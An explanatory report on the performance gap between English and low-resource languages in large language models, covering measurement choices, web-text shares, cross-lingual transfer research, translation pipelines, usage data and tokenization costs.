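# Will frontier AI gains spread to underserved languages, or will the gap widen?

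## What the language gap is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People use them in a hundred or more languages, but they work best in English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, says current systems cannot perform equally well in languages with far less digital presence than English. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages fit that description. Each new generation of frontier models, the most capable available at a given date, scores higher in English. It is much less clear whether speakers of other languages get the same gains, get them later or fall further behind.

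The language gap is the difference between a model's performance in English, or in a group of well-documented languages, and its performance in another language on the same task. Researchers often measure it by translating an English test, or benchmark, so that every language gets the same questions. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) argues that translation errors can distort the result.

The measured size of the language gap depends on which language is the baseline. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compares how well models understand the same evidence in different languages. The average score across 16 target languages was 0.077 below the English score but only 0.016 below the score for Portuguese, another high-resource language, so most of the gap is between English and other languages.

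### How developers train a model, and why the amount of text matters

Developers start by collecting text, mostly from the web, then clean it and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start with random values. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The parameters come to encode grammar, without anyone programming in its rules, and many facts, because both help predict text.

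Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves tasks. Developers train the model on worked examples and reward answers that people prefer or that software confirms are correct, such as the solution to a maths problem. This takes less computing power than pretraining but far more human labour.

A language with little text is at a disadvantage in both stages of training. Its words and sentence patterns rarely appear in pretraining, so the parameters get few corrections on them, and in post-training developers have fewer worked examples and fewer annotators who speak it. The text that does exist may also be of low quality. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) says that the data for languages such as Swahili and Burmese are scarce and of poor quality, and do not represent the languages or their cultures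 well.

School arithmetic is a fairly clean test of how much this matters, since the right answer is the same in every language. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate 100 word-problem templates into 15 languages, generated 30,000 questions from them, and fitted a single statistical model to the answers of many open models. Of the language traits they tested, the amount of web text was the strongest predictor of success, well ahead of grammatical distance from English. They found that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi, a major language of western India, as a model with 10 billion does in English.

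### How unequal the text is

Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages that developers widely use for pretraining. A language's Common Crawl share, the percentage of the archive's pages in that language, is a rough measure of how much training data the language has. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports a share of 41.06% for English and less than 6% for every other language in its list of 30. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, have 0.0001% each.

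The crawl behind these percentages holds 1.97 billion pages, as Foppiano, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) report in *March 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. That works out to roughly 800 million pages in English and about 2,000 in Fijian.

A language's number of speakers is a poor predictor of its number of pages. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and a share of 0.038%, or some 750,000 pages, which is around two pages per speaker. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but a share of 0.010%, or some 200,000 pages, which is around one page per 400 speakers. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low figure to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet.

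The share is only a rough measure. The software that sorts pages by language probably misses some in non-Latin scripts, so the true figure for Dzongkha is likely higher. Estimates of the web's language mix also differ. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) attributes nearly half of all web addresses to English, while OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at about 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19%. Developers can also train a model on a different mix of languages from the one they find on the web. Among the open models that Enevoldsen and colleagues tested, English ranges from 40% of the pretraining data in one family to 90% in another. But Fijian would still have little training text, because repeating its 2,000 pages or giving them extra weight adds no new text.

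### What "low-resource" means

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and labelled data for training models, and a low-resource language has little. The best-known classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets each has. Labelled datasets contain text that people have marked up with, say, translations or answers. The paper used the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and counted labelled datasets in two standard catalogues.

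| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Amharic | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
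| 4 | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The counts are from 2020, and some languages will have moved up since, but the overall distribution has held. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a cleaned collection of web text in 2,282 languages, rates 13 of them as high in data, 142 as medium, 124 as low and 2,003 as very low.

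Class 1 includes both Cherokee, which has around 2,000 speakers, and Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions in northern India and Nepal. The classes are based on available data, which depend as much on where people write a language as on how many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviews 150 research papers and finds no agreed definition of "low-resource". Definitions in the papers variously draw on a language's political and economic standing, its speakers and their access to devices, the dictionaries, datasets and software that exist for it, and how much say its community has over what gets built. These factors are causally linked. In Kenya, for instance, English and Swahili dominate government, schooling and the media, so there is little writing in the smaller languages to collect.

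This distinction matters because Bhojpuri and Amharic have enough speakers to form a market and, in principle, to produce far more text than anyone has yet gathered. No data collection effort can produce as much text or as large a market for a language with 2,000 speakers.

### Four ways to measure the gap

In a hypothetical example, an older model answers 90% of a test's questions correctly in English and 60% in another language, while a newer model answers 95% and 80% correctly. Whether the gap has narrowed depends on how one measures it.

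The simplest measure is the difference in points. It starts at 30 and ends at 15, so the gap has halved. Most headline figures use this measure. On *HealMed* (2026), a medical test, the best open model scored 21.7 points lower on average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six higher-resource languages. Such averages can hide differences between languages. Across the models tested, the losses were concentrated in Swahili and Zulu, while scores fell about as much in Thai as in Japanese and Chinese. A difference in points is easy to understand, and it shows how many more questions in a hundred go wrong for speakers of a language.

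The ratio of error rates compares mistakes instead. In English the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and in the other language from 40% to 20%. The second language has four times as many errors both before and after, so by this measure the gap has not changed. The ratio suits uses where each mistake does harm, such as medical advice.

The difference in log-odds is based on the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. For the older model, the odds are 90/10 = 9 in English and 60/40 = 1.5 in the other language, an odds ratio of 6. For the newer model, they are 95/5 = 19 and 80/20 = 4, a ratio of 4.75. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the odds, which turns these ratios into differences of 1.79 and 1.56. By this measure, the gap has narrowed only modestly.

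A fixed increase in log-odds adds many percentage points to a score near 50% but few to a score near 100%. The arithmetic study by Enevoldsen and colleagues uses log-odds. In their fitted model, a language with one standard deviation more web text (on a logarithmic scale) has a log-odds advantage of 0.77, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would lift a score of 50% to about 68%, but a score of 90% only to about 95%. A gap in log-odds is also the same size whether one counts successes or errors, unlike a plain ratio.

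Finally, lag is the time between models reaching a given score in English and reaching it in another language. Researchers already use a similar measure to compare groups of models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the older model came out in January 2025 and the newer one in January 2026, and that models first reached 60% in English in January 2023 and 80% in July 2023. The other language then lagged English by 24 months at 60% and by 30 months at 80%, so the gap has widened on this measure.

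| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 30 | 15 | Halved |
| Ratio of error rates | 4 | 4 | Unchanged |
| Odds ratio (log-odds difference) | 6 (1.79) | 4.75 (1.56) | Somewhat narrower |
| Lag | 24 months | 30 months | Wider |

Lag is the natural unit for a forecast because it measures how long people will wait. But until a language reaches a given score, only its minimum lag is known. Lag also varies with the test. *How far behind are open models?* dates when each group of models first reached a given score, and puts open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

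Disagreement between measures is an old problem in public health. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) gives the example of infant deaths in the United States between 1950 and 1988. The difference between the Black and White rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, but the Black rate went from 64% above the White rate to 107% above it.

They also work out when the two measures move in opposite directions. If both groups' rates are falling, the relative gap shrinks only when the absolute gap falls by a larger percentage than the leading group's rate. The invented example is exactly at that threshold, since English errors and the point gap both fell by half and the ratio did not change. If the other language had ended at 78% instead of 80%, the point gap would still have dropped from 30 to 17, but the error ratio would have risen from 4 to 4.4.

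### The ceiling effect

English was already at 90%, so its score could rise by only 10 points, while the other language's could rise by 40. The test therefore could not have shown a large improvement in English. When a gap appears to narrow because the leading score has little room left to rise, the narrowing is called a ceiling effect.

Suppose the newer model takes a harder test and scores 50% in English, and the odds ratio between the languages stays at 4.75. It would then score about 17% in the other language, a gap of 33 points, compared with 15 on the easy test. The odds ratio may differ between tests, but the example shows why a shrinking point gap on an old, nearly solved test is weak evidence about newer abilities.

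The narrowing still matters. A speaker of the second language used to get 40 wrong answers in a hundred and now gets 20, which is a large improvement. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Once a model can translate a clinic's appointment letter without mistakes in both languages, the gap on that task has closed for good.

Log-odds can also mislead, because they are very sensitive to small differences between scores near 100%. Scores of 99.9% and 99% differ by less than one point, but their odds ratio is about 10, and a handful of badly translated questions could produce that gap.

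### Three views of where the gap is heading

The convergence view is that frontier gains will spread to most languages and shrink the gap through cross-lingual transfer, in which training on data in one language improves performance in another. The divergence view is that unequal data and unequal commercial incentives will keep the gap open or widen it. The conditional view is that the gap will close for some languages but not others, depending on how much data they have and who invests in them.

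## The case that gains will spread through transfer between languages

In the arithmetic study by Enevoldsen and colleagues, a model needed only about three times as many parameters to do as well in Marathi as in English, even though Marathi has only a tiny fraction of the web text that English has. If a model had to learn arithmetic separately in each language, it could hardly do sums in Marathi at all, so much of its skill in Marathi must come from text in other languages.

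Proponents of convergence generalise from cases like this. The strongest version of their view is that models store much of what they learn in a form common to many languages, so a new language needs only enough text to connect its words to that shared knowledge. Where even that text is missing, a system can translate a question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Developers can also teach new skills in several languages at once during post-training by translating the English examples. If all of this is right, improving a model in English improves it in almost every language.

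### One set of concepts for many languages

A model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's internal state, and the last layer turns that state into a prediction of the next token. Researchers can read and change the state at any layer, so they can check whether sentences with the same meaning in different languages produce similar states.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Anthropic published on its own research site, examines what happened inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept, such as smallness or the French language. Of the 27 features in the parts of the mechanism that looked multilingual, 20 were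 active in all three languages, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the study's simplified diagrams for all three prompts.

They then edited the features to see whether the answer changed as expected. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese too. When they replaced smallness with heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language of the prompt changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These edits are better evidence than overlap alone, because they show that the model uses the shared features to answer. But the synonym features had to be six times their natural strength to change the answer to a synonym, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

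The comparison with a smaller model matters most for a forecast. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and counted the features active for both versions of a paragraph as a proportion of those active for either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and high in the middle ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. The increase was especially large between Chinese and English or French, which use a different script. If sharing keeps growing with scale, each larger model will transfer more of its English ability to other languages. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and all three languages are high-resource.

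Other groups have found the same pattern in open models. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal states of four models on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Sentences and their translations had more similar states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. The paper also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an earlier layer to see which word the state is closest to. When Llama-3, which is trained mostly on English, read Chinese text, its states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, which is trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English.

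Wu and colleagues also took the difference between Llama-3's states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's state while it continued Spanish and Chinese passages. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as the same edit with Spanish or Chinese words did, with little loss of fluency.

Researchers disagree about whether the common form is neutral between languages or is really English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked for English words in the middle layers of four models as they wrote French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while small grammatical words mostly did not. For Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English ranged from 71% in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four, to 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual. Edits using English words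 also steered the output better than edits using words from the output language, which would be odd if the common form were neutral.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which started this debate with a study of Llama-2, offers a milder interpretation, in which the middle layers hold concepts rather than English words, and the concepts lie closer to English because the training text was mostly English. Anthropic's researchers similarly concluded that Haiku's middle layers are multilingual but that English is its default output. The dispute matters less for convergence than it may seem, because a skill learned in English is available to other languages under either interpretation. However, if the middle layers lean heavily on English, they will represent concepts with no good English equivalent less well.

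A skill could only transfer this way if different languages lead models to organise meaning similarly. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with models that had each seen only one language. They fitted a rotation, which turns one model's space of internal states without stretching it, to line up the English model's states for a set of sentences with another model's states for the translations. They then took the English model's state for one country, applied the same rotation and inserted the result into the German model as it completed a sentence about another country's capital. This made the inserted country's capital more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the inserted state came from the German model itself and about 50% for random states. Across five languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the rate ranged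 from 66% to 85%.

This is strong support for the idea that the shared structure comes from the world that texts describe, not just from training on many languages together. The evidence for low-resource languages is weaker. For Swahili, Amharic, Tagalog and Uzbek, Zhou and colleagues checked only how similar the states were to English ones, not whether facts could be transferred between models. The similarity was about as high as for French or Chinese, but it rose steadily as the models' training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, so a language still needs text of its own before its structure closely matches that of English.

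### How much text a new language needs

If the concepts are already in place, a model learning Swahili has to learn which Swahili words go with them. That should take much less text than learning about the world from Swahili alone.

*Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (Sedova, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of transfer between languages, run at Apple. The researchers kept only about 350 million tokens each of German, French, Chinese and Hindi, to imitate a low-resource language. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on this text alone, or on a mixture that was 97.5% English. In a third version, they also replaced many of the English words in the mixture with translations from Wiktionary, an online dictionary. For German, this produced ungrammatical text that mixed the two languages, but words for the same thing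 appeared in the same contexts. The table gives average scores on translated tests of science, common sense and general knowledge.

| Language | Scarce text only | With English added | With English and dictionary swaps | Ample text in the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.7 | 43.5 | 44.5 | 45.3 |
| French | 36.7 | 44.5 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| Chinese | 42.3 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| Hindi | 37.9 | 38.4 | 39.6 | Not available |

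Adding English closed 70–80% of the gap between scarce and ample text in German, French and Chinese, and the dictionary swaps closed some of the rest, which is clear evidence of transfer. In Hindi, however, English added only half a point, and since blind guessing would score about 35 on the tests, none of these models had learned much that they could detect. Sedova and colleagues report that their findings also hold for Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic and Igbo, but the available dictionaries for such languages are much smaller, with 4,197 entries for Swahili against 48,195 for German.

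How much text is "enough" depends on the language. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, followed EuroLLM, a small model for mainly European languages, through 26 stages of pretraining. At each stage they took the model's internal state for a concept such as "mill" and averaged it over translations between several languages. They then inserted this average while the model was translating an unrelated word between two other languages. If the model produced the word for "mill" in the right output language, the concept was shared across languages. This worked from early in training, but how well it worked for a language depended on that language's share of the training data.

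Estonian and Finnish each made up around 1% of EuroLLM's data, or roughly 40 billion tokens, while many low-resource languages have less than one billion. The model largely failed to translate words into or out of Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its data. Cantonese was not in the data either, yet the model translated it fairly well, probably because it is similar to Mandarin. A language with a well-documented relative seems to need much less text of its own.

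Developers do not have to start from nothing, since they can continue the pretraining of an existing model on text in the new language. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, did this at Microsoft for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori. They cleaned the available text, added English educational text that they had machine-translated, and trained a separate expert model for each language. They then combined the expert with the original model by arithmetic on the parameters:

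merged model = base + α × (instruction-tuned − base) + β × (expert − base)

Here "base" is the original model after pretraining, and α and β set how much of each change to keep. The first difference contains what the model learned about following instructions, mostly in high-resource languages, and the second contains what the expert learned about Chichewa or Māori. Adding them gives a model that follows instructions in the new language, without further training. The merged models scored about 12% higher on average than strong multilingual models on 12 tests, and versions with 4 billion parameters beat a standard model with 27 billion.

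*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a similar result for Cantonese. Fewer than one billion tokens were enough to add local knowledge and vocabulary, and the same kind of arithmetic carried over the ability to follow instructions without further training. But training the model to write out its reasoning in Cantonese could damage its abilities, because there were so few examples to train on. A supporter of the convergence view can answer that the model should reason in whatever language it reasons in best.

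### Translating into English and back

For languages with almost no text, the fallback is to pair an ordinary model with a translation system. The system translates the user's question into English, the model answers in English, and the system translates the answer back. The model needs no changes, so speakers of these languages can use each new frontier model as soon as it comes out.

Zamir and colleagues tried this for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. Their translation system, built from matched texts such as news articles and children's books, scored about 4 points higher than a commercial one on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Answering through translation was about 14% more accurate than asking the model directly in Inuktitut.

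The weakness of this approach is that the English model receives only the translation, so it cannot recover anything lost in translating the question, and nobody corrects errors in translating the answer. For example, Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise, so "hour two" in the morning means eight o'clock. If the system translates this literally, the time in a question about when to take a medicine will be six hours off, and the model can give a dangerous answer even if its reasoning is sound.

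Translation can also be accurate word by word and still read badly. In Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes Vietnamese models that relied on automatic translation and often failed because the phrasing was unnatural and culturally wrong. He thinks translation is a good way to start but is unlikely to solve the problem.

Imperfect translation also limits how far the gap can narrow. Suppose translation keeps the essential meaning of 80% of questions and the model gets the rest wrong. When the English score is 50%, the other language scores 40%, a gap of 10 points. When the English score rises to 90%, the other language scores 72%, so its speakers gain a great deal but the gap widens to 18 points. Translation has to improve as well for the gap to close.

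### Post-training in several languages

Many recent gains in model abilities come from post-training, which developers do mostly with English examples. If the skills learned this way did not transfer to other languages, newer models could widen the gap between English and those languages, even with good transfer in pretraining.

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between languages in 220 training runs. They used five open models: Qwen-3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion. One task was school maths, with 10,000 worked examples per language. The other was API calling, in which the model turns a user's request into a correctly formatted command for another program. For each task, they trained each model on 22 mixtures of one to ten languages. Every language in a mixture had the same examples in translation,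 so adding a language added no new problems.

They first compared English-only training with training in English plus one other language. When the test was in the added language, the median gain was 8.4 points in maths and 9.3 in API calling. When the test was in a language that neither mixture contained, the gains were smaller, at 1.6 points in maths and 3.4 in API calling. Even English improved, by 3.4 points in maths and 0.9 in API calling. The gains in languages outside both mixtures matter most for convergence, because nobody will write post-training examples in thousands of languages. The model has to improve in languages it isn't trained on, and it did in about three-quarters of the comparisons.

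As the mixtures grew to ten languages, scores kept rising in the low-resource languages but levelled off in the high-resource ones, as one would expect if post-training narrows the gap. The one exception was the smallest model, Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters, on API calling. Its scores peaked at four training languages for the high-resource group and five for the low-resource group, then fell slightly, probably because a model that small lacks the capacity for the task in so many languages. The larger models showed no such decline, and frontier models are far larger, so the exception is more relevant to models for phones than to frontier models.

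Dhaliwal and colleagues tested whether training on a variety of other languages can replace training in the language itself. They compared a model trained on nine languages, none of them the test language, with one trained on English and the test language. For high-resource languages, the nine-language model always did at least as well. For low-resource languages, it matched the other model in only 62.5% of cases and never beat it. The low-resource languages were Bengali and Swahili, which each have at least tens of millions of speakers and much more text than most languages. The study also covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters and primary-school maths. It shows that multilingual post-training is cheap and helps, but not that it would bring performance in Fijian level with English.

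### What the argument predicts

If transfer works as the convergence view describes, the gap should shrink fastest on tasks whose content is the same in every language. These include arithmetic, programming, science and general knowledge, such as the boiling point of water or the causes of the First World War. For these tasks, the model needs the user's language only to understand the question and state the answer, which is often a number or a short phrase. A new reasoning ability should therefore appear in most languages in the same model that introduces it in English.

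The gap should shrink slowest for local knowledge and fluent writing. A model can't learn from English text how a village in Malawi settles a land dispute if nobody has written about it in English. Fluent writing depends on word choice, idiom and grammar, which differ between languages even when the concepts are shared. The Cantonese project fits this division, since instruction following carried over on its own while local knowledge and vocabulary needed Cantonese text.

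If this view is right, larger models should also have smaller gaps between languages, as the comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests, and languages with a well-documented relative should catch up first. The view would be much less plausible if scores on hard reasoning tests stayed far apart across languages as models grew, because reasoning ought to transfer most easily.

### Shared concepts do not guarantee good output

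The main objection is that a model can represent the right answer internally and still fail to output it. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, on translating 400 words between 108 language pairs. The study used the logit lens to check whether a correct word in any language appeared in the middle layers, then checked whether the final answer was correct in the requested language.

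Llama-3.1 gave the right final answer 35% of the time on average. In about 59% of its failures, the right concept had appeared at an earlier layer, but the model had failed to put it into the target language. Such cases made up more than half of all failures for 78% of the language pairs with Llama-3.1 and 65% with Aya-23. For translation from Spanish into Marathi, they accounted for 91% of Llama-3.1's failures. The method counts a correct word in any other language at any earlier layer as success, so it probably overstates how often the model had reached the right concept. Even so, the difference between languages was mostly in the last step, putting the concept into the target language.

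A model can also fail to understand the question. When translating single words from Telugu, Aya-23 often failed to reach the right concept, even when the target language was French. Writing a paragraph of advice is harder than translating single words, because the model has to find the right word many times and also get the grammar right.

Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, found a sign of the same problem in the last layer of nine open models. Across 30 languages, the less text a language had, the more its words crowded together in the model's internal space, which makes it harder for the model to pick out the right next word. They then continued training each model in ten African languages, with a penalty for crowding. The penalty reduced crowding a lot but improved scores only slightly, and only in the larger models. Crowding therefore seems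 to be more a result of scarce text than the main cause of poor output.

Supporters of the convergence view have a good reply to this objection. If models fail mostly at the last step, then the part that takes the most resources, learning to reason and learning about the world, has already transferred. The model still has to learn to write the language, but the Chichewa and Māori models show that this is possible with limited text. Scale also seems to help. When Bafna and colleagues repeated their test on four language pairs with a version of Llama-3.1 about nine times larger, it found the right concept about as often as the smaller one but expressed it correctly more often. Failures at the last step were still common, however.

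The case for transfer is much weaker for languages with very little text. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (2025) finds that giving a model a few examples or some light extra training works best when the model already has some grasp of the language, based on tests in 20 low-resource languages. Zamir and colleagues put the minimum text needed to add a language to a model at around 5 million words. Models trained on less produce unintelligible output, which leaves only translation, and translation systems also need text to learn from.

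## The case that unequal data will keep the gap open

Transfer reduces the amount of text a language needs, but someone still has to collect that text, train on it and check the results. The divergence view is that for most languages nobody has enough reason to. Its supporters add that a weak model discourages people from using AI in their own language, which gives developers even less reason to improve it. The argument is a feedback loop:

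1. The web holds far more text per speaker in some languages than in others, so models learn some languages much better.
2. Developers tune and test models mainly in languages with many paying users, which adds to the difference.
3. In other languages, models work badly and often cost more, so people use them less or switch to English.
4. Developers then get less data and revenue from those languages, so the next model starts with the same disadvantage or a larger one.

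The loop can continue even if transfer works. Every language can improve with each new model while the gap stays open, as long as English improves about as fast.

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI company Cohere, calls this a vicious cycle. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) describes the whole cycle and traces it to the advantage European languages gained under colonial rule, which carried over into software and the web. The World Bank and Stanford HAI make the more modest claim that models underperform where data are scarce and that closing the gap will take deliberate investment in data, computing power and local developers. Their claim is a forecast of what happens if nobody steps in, so it is compatible with the conditional view.

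### How far text and speakers diverge

Khanna and Li scored 7,613 languages on their strength offline and online. The offline score combines the number of native speakers with a rating of how well each generation passes the language on. The online score combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, language archives and Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. About 2,000 languages, or 27%, scored high offline and low online, and Khanna and Li call these "Invisible Giants". Only 6% showed the opposite pattern. They also cite Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little text on the platforms that supply training data.

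The label "Invisible Giants" is an exaggeration. Khanna and Li describe these languages as having millions of speakers, but only a few hundred languages have even one million. They also say they divided high from low at the median, yet 60% of languages come out high on the offline score, which a median split cannot produce, so the exact count means little. The imbalance is real, though, and it agrees with the Common Crawl shares and the classification by Joshi and colleagues.

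### Where developers put their effort

Neither the amount of web text nor the number of speakers fully explains which languages developers prioritise. Burkert and colleagues put ten languages in their top tier, partly because every major AI developer gives them dedicated post-training and testing. Korean and Arabic are in this tier, with Common Crawl shares of 0.84% and 0.65%. Czech and Indonesian have larger shares, at 1.15% and 1.10%, but don't get this treatment. Indonesian also has more speakers than Korean, about 200 million against 80 million. Burkert and colleagues relied on their own judgement to assign the tiers, because companies don't publish how they divide their budgets between languages.

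Economic weight already shaped language technology before chatbots. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021), Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig counted the papers that mention each language by name in the field's main archive, which holds more than 60,000 papers. The approximate GDP of a language's users predicted these counts with much less error than the number of users did, although the two measures are closely correlated. Papers that covered more languages gained no more citations, so researchers had little career incentive to look beyond English. These findings concern academic papers, not company spending.

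Peppin and colleagues argue that newer training methods add to the advantage of languages that models already handle well. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models and use models to grade the answers, and both methods work best in those languages. Earlier research had found that models grade text inconsistently in low-resource languages, so Burkert and colleagues designed their translation test to avoid such grading. Each tested model translated a sentence out of English and back, and the grading models compared only the two English versions.

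Synthetic text can also help low-resource languages, as the machine-translated material for Chichewa and Māori did. But someone has to choose to produce and check it, and that work can be interrupted. Peppin and colleagues describe Aya, a volunteer project that Cohere's research lab ran to collect training examples in 101 languages. Its Burmese group started with 35 motivated volunteers, then stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

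### Do people use AI less where it works badly?

The most direct evidence that language affects AI use comes from Microsoft. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of working-age people who use AI across 147 countries and economies. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries where the dominant language is low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) estimates these shares from data sent back by Microsoft's own products, which have poor coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

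Most of that difference could have nothing to do with language, because countries with low-resource languages also tend to be poorer. Misra and colleagues therefore adjusted for GDP per person, access to electricity, access to the internet and the age of the population. They first used these factors to estimate how likely each country was to have a low-resource dominant language. Among the countries without one, they then gave more weight to those that most resembled the low-resource group. Under the usual formula, a comparison country with probability p gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so one at 80% counts 16 times as much as one at 20%. They then fitted a model that predicts the share of AI users from the same factors and from whether the dominant language is low-resource.

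The model predicted that 12.1% of people in these countries would use AI if their dominant languages were not low-resource. The actual figure was 10.0%. The study's headline figure of about 20% is this 2.1-point shortfall as a percentage of actual use. As a percentage of expected use, it is about 17%. Language accounts for less than a fifth of the raw gap of 11 points.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other statistical methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but for two of them the interval just includes zero. After weighting, the comparison group is only as informative as about 21 equally weighted countries, because few countries with well-documented languages are as poor and as badly connected as the low-resource group.

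A correlation across countries also can't show that poor model quality causes the shortfall. The study doesn't adjust for literacy, schooling or the share of people in office jobs. All three may be lower in the same countries, which could reduce AI use there. National averages can't show whether the people who don't use AI are the ones who speak only a low-resource language. Even if language is the cause, the study can't separate the effect of bad answers from that of high prices or a lack of apps with menus in the local language.

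Another problem is how Misra and colleagues classified countries. They count Angola, Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo as high-resource, presumably because of Portuguese and French, although many people there mainly speak other languages. They count Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although its official language is also French. Including countries with many speakers of low-resource languages in the comparison group probably makes the estimated gap too small. Misra and colleagues report similar or larger gaps when they changed the classification rules.

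If the loop were strong, the shortfall should grow. Misra and colleagues found no significant change between 2024 and 2025 (estimate 0.08 points, interval −1.2 to 2.0). One year is too short to rule out a slow divergence, but the result doesn't support a fast one.

In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. African languages were almost absent from the chats.

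Daepp and Slaughter then compared each language's use with the average score of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a translated test of knowledge and reasoning. Languages scoring below about 65 generally had less than 1% as much use as English, whatever their exact score. Above that, use was higher and rose with the score. The five African languages on the test averaged 41, compared with 65 for the twelve languages from Europe and the Americas.

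This pattern is consistent with people giving up on a language until models become good enough in it. But the study is descriptive, and other explanations are possible. Schoolwork was the most common use in most low-income countries, and many students there study in English, so they might write to a chatbot in English however good its Hausa was. Early adopters of new technology also tend to be better educated. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and nobody knows whether the threshold still holds.

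### The same text costs more in some languages

A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 to 200,000 entries, which developers build from sequences that occur frequently in a sample of text. A common English word is usually a single token. A word from a language that is rare in the sample breaks into many short tokens, sometimes down to single bytes. Each letter of the Ethiopic script, used for Amharic, takes three bytes, so one letter can become three tokens. Companies that build services on a model usually pay per token, so text in these languages costs them more to process. The extra tokens also slow replies and leave less room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can handle at once.

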